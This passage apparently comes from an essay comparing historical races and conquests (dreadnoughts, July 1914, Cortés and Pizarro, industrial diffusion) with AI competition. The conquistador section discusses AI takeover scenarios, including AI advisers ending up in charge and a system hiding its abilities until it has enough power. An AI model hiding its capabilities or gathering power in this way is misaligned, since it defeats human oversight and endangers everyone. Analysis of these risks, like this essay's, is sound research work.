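Britain had little to gain by waiting, because the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships. Germany's first dreadnought entered service in October 1909, nearly three years after Britain's. That year British ministers, fearing that Germany was building faster than it admitted, ordered eight dreadnoughts instead of four. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the increase, later wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts. By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and Germany 17, counting the faster but more lightly armoured battlecruisers.

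The new design therefore reset the count, but within eight years Britain was ahead by 1.7 to one, close to its old ratio. It had more shipyards and did not have to pay for a large conscript army. In the terms of the RAND model, *A* − *B* was small. Coming second set Germany back three years, but it could still compete. Britain would not have stayed ahead if it had built more slowly after coming first.

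The naval race ended without a treaty. In 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a limit on shipbuilding, but Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war, and Britain refused. Germany gave up the race because it was by then more worried about France and Russia on land. It put much of its new military spending into the army, and in 1913 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built up the fleet, accepted a ratio of about 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. In *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, Gavin still counts the race among the long-term sources of the tension that led to war.

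AI developers cannot count on the same conditions. Battleships took two or three years to build in shipyards that foreign agents could watch, and governments still misjudged each other's plans. A laboratory can train a model out of sight and run thousands of copies at once. But computing power is a close counterpart to Britain's advantage in shipyards, because a rival cannot get it by downloading files.

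### The mobilisations of July 1914

Many writers use the outbreak of the First World War as a warning about speed. Ham's *War by train timetable* recounts the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. Roberts uses the same story in a personal newsletter to explain how AI could bring disaster.

Railways had made speed valuable. In 1870 Prussia had nine lines to the French front and France had four, according to Zeng (2025), and Prussia had its forces at the border in 20 days. By 1914 Germany planned to send most of its army against France, win quickly, and then move the troops by rail to face Russia. The plan could work only if Russia mobilised slowly. Gavin explains that once one country began to mobilise, the others had to follow or risk defeat, which left little time for diplomacy.

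The last days of the crisis seem to fit this account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Russia decides on secret preparations for mobilisation |
| 28 July | Helmuth von Moltke, head of the German general staff, warns that Germany's position is getting worse every day |
| 29 July | The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learns that Russia is mobilising against Austria; Britain warns Germany that it would probably join a war |
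| 30 July, 3 a.m. | Bethmann demands that Austria accept a negotiated settlement |
| 30 July, later | Russia orders general mobilisation |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |

Russia's leaders first considered a partial mobilisation to pressure Austria. Their generals persuaded the Tsar that this would leave Russia vulnerable if Germany joined in, according to Meduza's *Dangers of a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025).

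In a 1990 article quoted in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the politicians gave up control of the decision rather than losing it to events. There was "only an abdication of control", he writes, because Bethmann chose to stop trying. The political leaders knew what mobilisation would probably lead to. Russia's secrecy about its preparations, for example, suggests that its leaders understood the risk.

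Trachtenberg returns to the question in *New Light on 1914?*, a debate published by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), and largely accepts the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short talks that might have succeeded. But those talks had begun in earnest only because mobilisation made war look likely. Bethmann had assumed that Russia was bluffing until its partial mobilisation changed his mind. Mobilisation therefore made a settlement more attractive but gave the diplomats less time to reach one.

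Germany's mobilization timetables in 1914 were less rigid than the generals said. On 1 August the Kaiser asked Moltke to send the army east and leave France alone, and Moltke replied that it was impossible. The general who had run the railway section later published a book arguing that the army could have done it.

Beliefs about the future may have mattered more than the trains. Moltke said in 1914 that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies but would not be in two or three years. Bethmann later called the war "in a certain sense" a preventive one. Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in France, where a senior general wrote on 30 July that there would never be a better occasion. In Fearon's model, Germany expected its rivals' later chance of winning, *p*₂, to be much higher than their current chance, *p*₁.

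The other two contributors to the debate think Trachtenberg spreads the blame too widely. Dale Copeland argues that Germany wanted a continental war before Russia grew too strong, while France and Russia mobilised because they thought war was days away. On this view, the exact order of the mobilisations hardly matters. Stephen Schuker replies that nobody was threatening Germany in 1914, so its leaders were fighting a danger they had largely imagined. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes a century of debate in which every consensus has been short-lived, which is a reason to doubt any confident lesson from the crisis.

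Belief in a first-strike advantage also played a part. Van Evera (1984) points out that machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, yet Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win short wars. In Fearon's analysis of surprise attack, this belief is more dangerous when states expect a short war with small losses. Suppose each side thinks that striking first raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. If each expects war losses worth 5% of what is at stake, no settlement satisfies both, but many do if the expected losses are 30%. Moltke, however, had predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and exhausting, so fear of later weakness fits his support for war in 1914 better than an expectation of quick victory does.

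Gavin compares the railways with cyberweapons, and most of the differences apply to AI as well. Everyone could see where the tracks ran and who was using them, while a state can hide a cyberweapon, change it quickly and deny having used it. The leaders of 1914 also had days to exchange telegrams, whereas two automated forces could exchange fire before a minister could respond. Political leaders could then truthfully say that they had lost control, but they would have chosen earlier to automate. Gavin suggests that better institutions for sharing information might have kept the 1914 crisis from becoming a world war, though they would not have removed the rivalries behind it.

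### The Spanish conquests in Mexico and Peru

AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that a small force with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a large part of the world. Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests to dispute the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

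Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Each captured the emperor and ruled through him for a time. Kokotajlo adds the example of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons.

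Cortés relied on local allies to defeat the Aztecs. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle.

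A small force can be decisive when its opponents are divided. Suppose 100,000 warriors fight for an empire and 95,000 against it, and each of 1,000 newcomers fights as well as ten warriors. The newcomers add the equivalent of 10,000 warriors to whichever side they join, enough to decide the war. If all 195,000 warriors united against them, the newcomers would have no chance. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. The allies had faced the commitment problem in Fearon's model, because they had strengthened a partner they could not hold to its promises.

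Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, objects that disease explains the conquests better than technology or strategy. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war. Estimates of the eventual death toll run from 60% to 90% of the population. Barnett also notes that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

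Kokotajlo replies that even after an epidemic kills 90% of a region's people, the gap is still enormous, since a region that had 10,000 times as many people as the invading force would still have 1,000 times as many. Barnett answers that a society that loses nine tenths of its people is much more than 90% weaker, because its chain of command also collapses. This is their main disagreement, and it cannot be settled by population figures alone. The timing in Mexico helps Kokotajlo's case, because by this account Cortés had captured the emperor and found allies before smallpox arrived. Disease also played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

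Failed expeditions are another reason for caution. Kokotajlo estimates that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, four of whom survived. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk also point out that Spain at first ruled through local elites and took a very long time to gain direct control. The evidence is also one-sided, since the conquerors wrote much of it. Gardiner argues in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts presented an exploitative project as a just war.

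Kokotajlo suggests that the modern equivalent might be a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. That is easier to imagine than an army of robots. But the Aztecs had never met a Spaniard, whereas developers can study an AI before they release it. Its opponents would probably also have AI systems. Those advantages would shrink if a system hid its abilities until it had enough power, much as Pizarro promised peace before ambushing the Inca emperor.

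### Who gains from a new industry

Technology also changes the balance of power over decades, whereas conquests and crises last days or years. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states gain most by spreading a general-purpose technology (one useful in nearly every industry) throughout their economies. The rival view is that power goes to the state that first dominates the most profitable new industries.

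Ding starts with Britain's industrial revolution. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, repair and adapt iron machinery for many trades. Ding argues that this widespread skill mattered more than Britain's lead in cotton textiles.

Comparing Germany with the United States gives a sharper test of whether dominating a new industry makes a country the leading economic power. The chemist William Perkin made the first successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, but by 1913 German firms made over four fifths of the world's supply. The United States still became the leading economic power. Ding argues that it did so because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories, helped by colleges that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

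The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person, in 1990 dollars, partly support this:

| | 1870 | 1913 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,190 | 4,921 | 54% |
| Germany | 1,839 | 3,648 | 98% |
| United States | 2,445 | 5,301 | 117% |

The United States overtook Britain, but Germany did not, even though it grew almost as fast as the United States. Both countries had more room than Britain to grow by copying existing methods. The United States also had more land and natural resources and a much larger home market. The figures are consistent with Ding's explanation, but also with these other ones.

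New technologies can take decades to spread. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines.

A country that adopts a new technology later can still overtake an earlier adopter if it spreads the technology through its economy faster. Suppose country A starts three years before country B and brings the technology to another 2% of its economy each year, while B manages 4% a year. B catches up six years after A started. By the tenth year, B uses the technology in 28% of its economy, compared with 20% in A.

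Ding applies the argument to AI and concludes that the United States and China are competing mainly over who can use it most widely. China's strength in research may matter less than its weaker record of getting new technology into ordinary firms. Ding therefore recommends that the United States train many more people to adapt AI to different industries, and focus less on guarding its breakthroughs. Armed forces also have to adapt to new technology, and Lindsay points out that gunpowder and aircraft required major changes in military doctrine and defence industries that not every state managed.

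AI could spread faster than electricity did. A firm can use a language model over its existing internet connection, and an AI agent might do some of the engineering work that Ding thinks a country needs trained people to do. Ding's theory also concerns economic power over decades, so it would do little to reassure a state whose rival could use AI to disable its defences within a month.

### How the choice of cases shapes the answer

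The five episodes give very different answers about first-mover advantage:

| Episode | Head start | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | No lasting dominance |
| Dreadnought | Nearly 3 years | A lead that Britain had to keep paying for |
| Mobilisation in 1914 | Days | No quick victory for anyone |
| Conquest of Mexico and Peru | Weapons and experience that the defenders lacked | Two empires |
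| Synthetic dyes | Dominance of a new industry | High profits, but not economic leadership |

Only the conquests support the idea that a small advantage can bring control over vastly larger opponents. Kokotajlo looked for successful conquerors, so the examples show that such conquests happen but give little evidence of how often. If 20 expeditions each had a 10% chance of conquering an empire, there would be about a 61% chance that at least two succeeded, and people would remember the successes longer than the failures.

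The case against first-mover advantage also relies on selection. The atomic monopoly ended while the American arsenal was still small. If the first Soviet test had come in 1953, when American intelligence expected it, the United States would have had more than 1,000 bombs and would already have tested a hydrogen device. A war or an ultimatum might then have looked very different. The outcome in 1949 shows how much advantage a four-year lead gave with a weapon that was slow to produce. The same lead could have given far more if the arsenal had grown faster.

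Even the choice of starting date changes the lesson people draw from the nuclear arms race. Many of the scientists who built the American bomb believed they were racing Nazi Germany, which had decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942. The lesson from that period is to check whether a rival is racing at all. The years after 1945, when only the United States had the bomb, show that a monopoly can bring little power. The Soviet test in 1949 shows that a monopoly can end years earlier than its owner expects.
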